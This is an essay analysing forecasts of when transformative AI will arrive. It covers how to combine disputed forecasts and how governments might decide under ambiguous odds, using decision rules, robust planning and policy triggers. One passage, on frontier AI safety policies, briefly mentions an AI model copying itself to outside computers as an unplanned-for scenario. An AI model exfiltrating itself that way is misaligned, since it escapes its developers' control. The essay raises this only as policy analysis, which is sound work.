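The mixture's median is in 2034, but none of the three forecasters has a median within three years of that date. If we spread the probability evenly within each period, the mixture gives 2034 less than 4%, compared with 15% each for 2027 and 2028. The five years from 2032 to 2036 together get about 16%. Someone who plans only for the mid-2030s because of the median is overlooking a 30% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2028 and a 25% chance that it doesn't arrive until after 2050.

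A mixture of forecasts is wider when the forecasters are less sure and when they disagree more. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their mean dates, so adding people who disagree with each other can widen it even if each of them is quite confident.

The result also depends on who is included. Leaving out Kokotajlo lowers the chance of arrival by 2028 from 30% to 15%, and leaving out Ord raises it to 40%. The method of averaging matters less. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities makes the mixture slightly narrower, with 26% by 2028 and 80% by 2050. A mixture still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the experts and their weights.

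### Whether the forecasters are peers

Equal weights make sense if the forecasters are equally reliable, or if nobody can tell who is better. Nobody can tell for dates of AGI, since none of these forecasts has come true or clearly failed. But Ord's "half the time" requires something closer to knowing that the forecasters are equally good, which doesn't follow from being unable to rank them.

Differences in evidence don't explain all of the disagreement. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a colleague on his research team compare their forecasts, which differ by factors of two or three for important milestones. They could see the same data and question each other for as long as they liked. This supports Ord's view that the disagreement won't go away soon, and suggests that much of it comes from assumptions the data don't test, such as how well AI research can proceed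 with a fixed supply of chips.

The forecasters aren't independent of each other either. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another researcher were developing. It also reports that Lifland moved his own median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and that he thinks this was partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, says Christiano's interview helped shorten his own timelines, so treating the two as independent forecasts would count some of Christiano's opinion twice.

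Shared influences greatly reduce what we gain by asking more people. Suppose each forecaster's date has a typical error of σ years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the typical error of a single forecast, σ, is six years and the errors are independent, averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the typical error to about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the average is still typically off by five years, and averaging only three forecasts would raise that to just 5.4 years.

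If forecasters share sources and mistakes, the truth could easily lie outside the range of their opinions, so even close agreement among them wouldn't justify a narrow forecast of arrival dates. But a shared bias calls for shifting the forecast as well as widening it. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated recent progress, so a combination of their forecasts would also have been too slow, whatever the weights.

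Ord's argument also gives him reason to think his own probability for the years before 2029 may be too low. Even Erdil, who represents long timelines in Ord's essay, now gives those years twice the probability that Ord does. Ord's milestone may be harder to reach, since it requires AI to have already doubled the rate of progress. But if he counts Erdil and Kokotajlo as peers, it is hard to justify a probability so far below both of theirs.

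### A wider distribution or a range of probabilities

If experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, a forecaster could keep all three as an imprecise credence instead of averaging them. This is more honest if the forecaster has no grounds for weighting the experts equally.

However, a mixture is easier to update on what happens. Suppose AI has not arrived by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo gave that outcome 40%, Erdil 80% and Ord 90%. Under Bayes's rule, their weights change from a third each to about 19%, 38% and 43%. The mixture's chance of arrival by the end of 2035 falls from 55% to (55% − 30%)/70%, or 36%.

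A set of probability functions doesn't assign weights to its members, so there are no weights to change. If we revise each forecast separately, the chance of arrival by 2035 is 62.5% for Kokotajlo, 25% for Erdil and 33% for Ord. The range is therefore 25% to 62.5%, and Kokotajlo still sets the upper end although he did worst on the only question that has resolved so far. We could add a rule for dropping forecasters who do badly, but its threshold would be another arbitrary choice.

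I think disagreement among forecasts is by itself a reason to use a wider distribution. If we also have no basis for weighting the forecasts, that is a reason to use an imprecise one. Both reasons apply to AI timelines. A forecaster can account for both by publishing a weighted mixture of the forecasts alongside the separate forecasts, so that readers can apply other weights.

### What frequent revisions reveal

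If people's distributions are too narrow, news will keep surprising them and their forecasts will swing widely. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident, but three months later they made one of their largest revisions. Mowshowitz worries that some people overreacted to METR's report, but thinks many of them should have updated months earlier.

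The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test of rational updating in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Suppose a forecaster repeatedly gives a probability *p* for the same yes-or-no question. Their uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement in their belief is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

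For example, a forecaster at 50% might expect tomorrow's news to move them to either 30% or 70%, with equal chances. In either case, the movement will be 0.2², or 0.04, and their uncertainty will fall by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21. The two are equal because a rational forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If *p* is the present probability and *q* is the next one, the expected value of (*q* − *p*)² and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal the expected value of *q*² minus *p*².

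Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2035 a 50% chance, lowers that to 25% after a slow year, and then raises it to 60% after a fast one. The movement is 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.185, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Moving this much while gaining so little certainty is what we would expect from someone who overreacts to each year's news.

A single path can't prove overreaction, because movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average. Suppose a perfectly rational forecaster starts at 50%, and the first year's news will move them to 25% or 75% with equal chances. If they drop to 25%, the second year's news has a 30% chance of moving them to 60% and a 70% chance of moving them to 10%. The weighted average is 25%, as it should be. This forecaster has a 15% chance of going from 50% to 25% to 60%, the path that looked like overreaction.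 On that path, movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.175. On the path that ends at 10%, it falls short by 0.075. Weighted by their 30% and 70% chances, these differences cancel out.

Kokotajlo's revisions look rather similar. In 2024 his median for AGI was 2027, so he must have given it more than an even chance of arriving before 2029. By early 2026, in the distribution that Ord discusses, that probability had dropped to about 28%, and in November it was above 50% again. If the first and last figures were both 60%, his movement was about 0.205, with no reduction in uncertainty. A rational forecaster who starts at 60% should expect a total movement of 0.24 before the question is settled, and Kokotajlo had already reached 85% of that.

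He may have responded correctly to slow progress in 2025 and fast progress in 2026, and people examine his record because he publishes so much of it. Testing many forecasters at once would help, but they tend to revise together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts from 2023 to April 2026. Most moved earlier up to 2025, and several then moved later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

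A median date can also swing by years with very little change in belief, because a small change in probability moves the median a long way when the distribution is wide. The median on Metaculus for a general AI system was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 two months later. It was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and November 2030 by the middle of that year. But if we interpolate between the published figures, the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 stayed between roughly 50% and 60% throughout, and the total movement was only about 0.02.

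### What a broad distribution leaves out

People who say that AI timelines are Knightian often want forecasters to stop naming a single year and to admit how little they know. Forecasters can do both by giving a broad distribution of dates. This is enough when the possible answers are clear and any sensible weighting of the experts leads to the same choice. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. A passenger can decide not to board without knowing exactly how reliable each expert is.

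The distribution is not enough when the choice depends on how much weight each forecaster gets. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028 is above 25%. The mixture puts that chance at 30%, which favours the precaution, but only because Kokotajlo is one of the three forecasters. A reader who sees "30%" can't tell whether it comes from a long record of similar cases or would halve if one person left the panel. Keynes called this missing information the weight of evidence, and widening the distribution doesn't supply it.

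A distribution over dates also doesn't describe the world on those dates. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still expect very different lives in 2040. Ord thinks that by 2035 a financial crash could have changed which AI companies lead, China could be ahead in chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment could be above 10%. He also told Wiblin that a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate with no work experience, and need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

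## What to do when the odds are disputed

Governments, companies and families have to make decisions about AI before anyone settles how likely transformative AI is. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that society should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee where it will lead, and the blogger Scott Alexander called this a fallacy, since not knowing the odds of a disaster doesn't make them low. They were arguing about extinction rather than when transformative AI will arrive, but anyone who thinks timelines are unknowable faces the same problem when deciding whether to prepare.

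### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen's argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. Every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is therefore a distant possibility, and none deserves special weight.
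3. Americans can't choose to stay as they are, because their long period of safety and slow technological change is ending anyway.
4. AI can bring immense benefits and help with other dangers, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
5. Therefore "we should take the plunge".

Cowen also argues that people who think hard about AI often become pessimistic because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how a complicated new world would work. The longer they argue, the gloomier they get. He doesn't think safety research is pointless, and has funded some of it.

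In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), Alexander says the argument goes straight from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He tries three ways of supplying the missing step and tests them on an imaginary hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

One is to say that hardly anything kills humanity, so the starship probably won't. But no starship has come before, and for AI people can pick the base rate they like. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. On the other hand, Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. (That count is rough, since some early humans evolved into their successors or interbred with them.)

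Another mistake is to list a hundred things the aliens might do, including killing us, and give each a 1% chance. Anyone could halve that chance by thinking of another hundred. The last mistake is to treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger exists. Alexander says doctors did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they took a lack of studies on whether the virus spread between people as a reason to relax.

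Alexander also goes too far when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knows nothing about the colour of a car can't give 50% each to red, blue and green. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI disaster. Grossi argues that being indifferent between the possibilities implies a higher probability of disaster than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to each other. For example, suppose any one of four safeguards would save us, and we give each a 50% chance of working. The chance that all four fail is about 6% if they are independent, but 50% if they work or fail together. Total ignorance about AI therefore doesn't imply a probability of 50%, or of 1%.

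Cowen complained in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him and had ignored history, China, Knightian uncertainty and the fact that AI was coming anyway. He also suggested that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

Cowen claimed that no single scenario deserves special weight, and that being open to new technology has served people well even though they couldn't foresee its effects. Read charitably, he never claimed that ignorance makes AI safe. A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2023) argues similarly that stopping or even slowing the printing press or electricity would have been a mistake.

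The record of past inventions is evidence that the next one won't kill everyone, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. After a hundred inventions that didn't kill everyone, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, which is about 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The record also could not have included a invention that killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

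Another problem with the claim about special weight is that many different scenarios can lead to extinction. If thirty of a hundred equally likely scenarios end in catastrophe, each scenario is a distant possibility, but the chance of catastrophe is 30%.

Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He says nobody can predict AI's long-term effects, but he expects the good ones to outweigh the bad considerably.

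Cowen's point that standing still isn't an option is much better, since it is wrong to compare AI with a world where nothing changes. He considers the objection that nobody would board an aeroplane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that we can't stay on the ground. But there are many choices between stopping AI and simply going ahead, such as inspecting AI systems before releasing them.

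*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* separates two reasons for dismissing AI risk. Some people may be confident that the risk is negligible, and more evidence about AI could settle a dispute with them. Others may accept that the risk isn't negligible but think we should ignore it anyway, so a dispute with them is about how to make decisions.

### One decision under several rules

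Suppose a government can prepare for transformative AI for $20 billion. If transformative AI arrives by 2035, preparation prevents a loss of $100 billion. If it doesn't, the money is wasted. Forecasters the government takes seriously put the chance anywhere from 10% to 70%.

| | Transformative AI by 2035 | None by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Lose 20 | Lose 20 |
| Don't prepare | Lose 100 | Lose 0 |

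Someone who maximises *expected value* compares the certain loss of 20 from preparing with the expected loss from not preparing, which is 100 times the probability, and so prepares if the probability is above 20%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 10% would not prepare, while one who puts it at 40% or 70% would.

The *maxmin* rule, which judges each act by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, also favours preparing. Preparing loses 20 whatever the probability, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 70 if the probability is 70%.

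*Minimax regret*, a decision rule that goes back to Leonard Savage, doesn't require probabilities. *Robust decision-making* (2025), a set of course slides, defines regret as the loss from choosing incorrectly. A government that prepares has a regret of 20 if transformative AI doesn't arrive, because it could have spent nothing. A government that doesn't prepare has a regret of 80 if it does arrive, because it loses 100 when it could have lost 20. Under this rule, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to prepare.

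The economist Truman Bewley proposed a more conservative rule in the 1980s. Under *Bewley's rule*, people leave the default only if a change looks better under every probability in their range. Here preparing looks better at 70% but worse at 10%, so a government without a programme doesn't start one. A government that already has a programme doesn't cancel it, even though it faces the same costs and odds.

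When the cost of preparing changes, the rules part:

| Cost of preparing | Expected value at 40% | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Bewley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 20 | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare | Keep the default |
| 45 | Don't | Prepare | Prepare | Keep the default |
| 60 | Don't | Prepare | Don't | Keep the default |
| 80 | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

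All four rules give the same answer when preparation is very cheap or very expensive. At costs in between, the choice of rule matters as much as the forecast, and each rule has a drawback.

Maxmin can lead to overspending. A government following it would spend 60 to prepare even though the expected loss might be only 10. The decision also doesn't depend on the lower end of the range, even if new evidence moved that end from 10% to 1%.

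Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen. If preparing costs 60, the government should do nothing under this rule, because the largest regret is 60 for preparing and 40 for doing nothing. Suppose the government could also choose a crash programme that loses only 10 if transformative AI arrives but 150 if it doesn't. Doing nothing would then have a regret of 90 if AI arrives, because the government could have lost 10 instead of 100. The largest regret would still be 60 for preparing, and it would be 150 for the crash programme, so the government should now prepare.

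Bewley's rule depends on what counts as the default, which may be as disputed as the odds. A drug regulator's default is to keep a new drug off the market until someone shows that it is safe, while an AI company's is to keep building. When Cowen says that standing still isn't an option, he in effect makes going ahead the default. But the rule doesn't make people passive in every respect. In *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, Gans (2025) applies Bewley's model to people who start companies and finds that the main Bayesian predictions about how they experiment, raise money and choose strategies still hold.

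A government could reasonably use expected value for small, repeated decisions, where gains and losses even out, and one of the more cautious rules for decisions that risk a loss it could never recover from. But no rule can correct a badly chosen range or a wrong estimate of the costs.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

The four rules are for choosing between fixed options. Looking for a better option is often more useful, and this is the aim of *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND designed for deep uncertainty. They call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which analysts agree on a best estimate and then find the plan that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) say in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this leads either to gridlock, because people argue about the estimate, or to overconfidence, because they trust it.

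Robust decision making starts with a plan instead. It has four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for what the futures in which the plan fails have in common.
4. They compare ways of fixing those failures, revise the plan and test it again.

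In 2007, a water agency in Southern California used the method to check its 25-year plan from 2005. The plan called for using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it didn't consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

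The plan failed only when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all together. Any one of these alone did little harm. RAND then tested the same plan with one change: the agency would compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which failed 25 times.

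The sampled futures cover a range of assumptions without predicting how likely each is, so failing in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean a plan has a 60% chance of failing. The method helped people who disagreed about the climate agree on a plan, because even those who doubted climate change could accept one that called for a response only if the gap appeared.

The method can also show that people are arguing about the wrong number. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Two government bodies estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The government's analysts had assumed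 Congress would pay them nothing, but at almost any other level of payment, the law saved money.

AI planners have nothing like the water agency's model. They would need one that connected AI progress to jobs, security and politics, and researchers disagree even about how AI progress affects further AI progress. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models instead of seeking a single correct one. This accounts for disagreement among researchers, but all the models could omit a factor nobody has thought of, and running a plan through more simulated futures would not reveal it.

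Exercises with people can fill part of this gap. Rich Girven says RAND has run 52 two-hour simulations of an AGI crisis, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Players can react in ways a programmer wouldn't have anticipated. But 52 runs are far too few to map where a policy fails, so the exercises are better for finding weaknesses than for showing that there are none.

Even without a model, planners can ask which policies would be useful across very different futures. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should hire technical experts, learn to evaluate AI systems, track their progress and set up forums for international coordination. These steps would help whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. But strict safety rules for the near future make sense only if timelines are short, and delaying help for workers makes sense only if they are long.

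They also warn that preparation may do harm if AI comes late. Badly designed regulation can protect large companies from start-ups, restrict open-source software and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. In the earlier example, the true cost of preparing could therefore be well above 20, and it would be as uncertain as the probability.

Other RAND researchers apply similar reasoning to national security. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had mostly not planned for the most difficult outcomes. They want leaders to plan for AI crises whether or not they expect rapid progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,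 Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient and building defences against rivals' military AI, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They intend this strategy to prevent disaster whatever course AI takes. Robust decision making is designed to test such claims, for example against a future in which a rival mistakes the defences for preparation for an attack.

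### Triggers, and how much warning they give

The water agency gained most from agreeing in advance what to watch and when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. They suggest that governments reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

One proposal is to tie different policies to different evidence. Security measures would respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, since an AI that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers could wait until signs of trouble appear in wages and employment. But governments need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to build these programs before they know whether they will need them.

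Whether to wait for a trigger depends on how often it gives enough warning. Return to the government that can spend 20 to prevent a loss of 100, and suppose it waits. If the warning comes in time, it spends 20. If the warning comes too late, it loses 100. There is also a 10% chance of a false alarm if transformative AI isn't coming by 2035, which wastes 20. If *p* is the chance that transformative AI arrives and *q* is the chance that the warning is in time, the expected cost of waiting is

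*p* × (20*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 20

Waiting is cheaper than preparing now only if *q* is above about 66% when *p* is 40%, or above 90% when *p* is 70%. When *p* is 10%, waiting is cheaper even if the warning never comes in time.

The government could also spend a little now on readiness, for instance by drafting laws and training staff, so that it can react faster. In the table, spending 5 on readiness raises the chance that the trigger gives enough warning from 50% to 90%. The last row shows what happens if AI progresses so fast that this chance is only 30% even with the spending.

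| Plan | Expected cost if *p* is 10% | If *p* is 40% | If *p* is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for the trigger | 7.8 | 25.2 | 42.6 |
| Spend 5 on readiness, then wait | 9.6 | 17.4 | 25.2 |
| The same, with short warnings | 14.4 | 36.6 | 58.8 |

When warnings are usually long enough, spending 5 on readiness is never much more than 5 worse than the best plan at any of these probabilities. A government could therefore adopt this plan without deciding which forecaster is right. Like the water plan, it fails badly only when things go wrong together, here when transformative AI is likely and warnings are short. Those two conditions probably occur together, because AI that speeds up its own development would make both more likely.

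The warning could be short. If a government sets its trigger at AI that can do a week's work (40 hours) and needs to be ready by the time AI can do a month's work (167 hours), it has about two doublings of the time horizon to prepare. That is roughly 14 months if horizons double every seven months, or eight if they double every four. An AI company can delay a release within days and a regulator can order extra tests within weeks, but eight months is very little time to pass a law and set up a national retraining scheme.

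People also have to be able to tell when the trigger has been reached. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it used in early 2026, so it might not be able to tell when AI can do several weeks of work. Mostly, only the AI companies know how much AI research AI has automated, and Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 left out the larger speed-up that its private version allowed for.

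Even a visible trigger may not lead to action. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to challenge it for years, yet policy hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because people disagree about what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use triggers to prompt a review.

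That is sensible when there is time for a review, but the argument for triggers in a fast-moving crisis is that people have already debated what to do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks people should prepare more of the response in advance. AI companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. Mengesha finds that these policies control each company's own releases well, but give little guidance on what other companies, governments or hospitals should do if prevention fails. For example, they don't cover a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself. One trigger could even weaken safeguards, because Anthropic has said it could lower the ones it requires if another developer passed a threshold without them.

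People who can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still say what they would do if they saw one coming. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared list of scenarios. In each plan, the organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. It might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act.

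Experiments with games about climate change support this. Players could prevent a shared disaster if together they contributed enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the others would do. A registry could reduce that uncertainty, but not uncertainty about where the danger begins, and companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. Too many false alarms would also make people ignore the triggers or demand weaker ones.

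### Hedging between early and late arrival

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord warns people, organisations and governments against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever credible timeline is most convenient, which he compares to a mayor hearing that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the uncertainty goes away, since that will probably happen only when transformative AI is about to arrive, and by then most of the good options will be gone.

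He recommends *hedging*, which means preparing for more than one possible arrival date. Most of the world should give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. Suppose each extra dollar does less good than the last, at a rate that makes the best budget split proportional to probability times importance. If early arrival has a 30% chance but preparing for it does twice as much good as preparing for later arrival, its share of the budget is (0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7), or about 46%.

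Ord worries that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Founding a research field, training students or building an organisation may take five or more years to produce results, but can do far more good than a quick project if there is time. His example is Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that has since attracted more than 10,000 members. Plans for late arrival should also depend less on who currently runs the leading companies and governments, because those people may be gone by then.

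Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years from the start of planning to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so a book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. It would still be the best choice if, before that reduction, it was more than 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project.

This conclusion depends less on the forecast than one might expect. Averaging Kokotajlo's, Erdil's and Ord's forecasts gives about a 41% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031, assuming the probability between 2029 and 2035 is spread evenly. The book then keeps 59% of its expected value, so it has to be about 1.7 times as valuable as the quick project to be worth choosing. Ord observes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many long projects would pass this stricter test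 too. He also notes a reason to favour work that has an effect now. Fewer people are doing it than will be later, and this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

### When nobody can tell which act is better

So far we have assumed that the gains and losses are known and only the odds are disputed. A deeper objection is that nobody can foresee the most important consequences. When Gutenberg was building his press, a sponsor could have predicted cheaper books and less work for scribes. But as Cowen says, the press also helped bring about the scientific revolution, the Wars of Religion and the spread of writings by Lenin and Hitler. These mattered far more than the price of books. If today's decisions about AI have effects like that, we may be unable to say which decision is better overall, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*.

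Slowing down AI is a good example. It might give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to adapt. It might also let less careful developers catch up, or allow chips to pile up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. All of these are serious possibilities, and we can't tell from the evidence how to weigh them.

Suppose slowing AI down has a foreseeable benefit of 80, but reasonable views of its long-term effects range from −1,000 to +1,000. Its total value then lies between −920 and +1,080. If someone finds a further benefit of 50, the range becomes −870 to +1,130, and we still can't say whether slowing down is good or bad. More research may not help unless it narrows the part of the range that matters. Under Bewley's rule, we would keep the default unless the foreseeable benefit rose above 1,000.

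The simplest reply is that unforeseen effects cancel out. If we have no reason to think an act's unknown effects are more likely to be good than bad, we can ignore them and decide based on the effects we can foresee. This works for many everyday choices. Taking a later bus might change who meets whom, and so who is born, but we have no reason to think those changes would be for better or worse. The reply works less well for slowing down AI, where there are strong, specific reasons on both sides. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls such cases *complex* cluelessness, to distinguish them from cases where we have no reasons either way.

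Someone forced to choose might slow AI down without believing that this is better on balance. A Bayesian would object, repeating Soares's point that every decision is a bet, and infer the belief from the choice. But someone who can't decide between two jobs may break the tie by taking the one nearer to home, and this needn't reflect a hidden estimate of which career would have the better consequences.

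Governments can also rely on reasons that don't depend on the distant future. They owe something to the people who elected them, and most people think it is wrong to put others in serious danger without their consent, whatever might follow in a thousand years. A government could fund retraining because workers will need it, which is probably how most officials would already justify the decision. This approach will not satisfy people who believe the far future matters most, since it sets aside the consequences they care about.

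Finally, people can try to keep their options open. If they can't tell whether an act will turn out well, they can prefer acts they could later reverse, and try to avoid outcomes such as extinction that would leave nobody to correct the mistake. This can also have unforeseen consequences, as when a delay lets someone else make an irreversible choice first. But it only requires predicting that later generations will know more than we do and still be able to act on it, not what they will want or learn.

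Cluelessness is also a problem for Cowen. If unforeseen effects dominate, neither people who want to go ahead with AI nor people who want to slow it down can show that their choice is better overall. The problem is least serious for preparations with clear near-term benefits, such as training inspectors or improving unemployment insurance, and most serious for attempts to steer the long-term course of AI, whether by pausing it or by racing to build it first.
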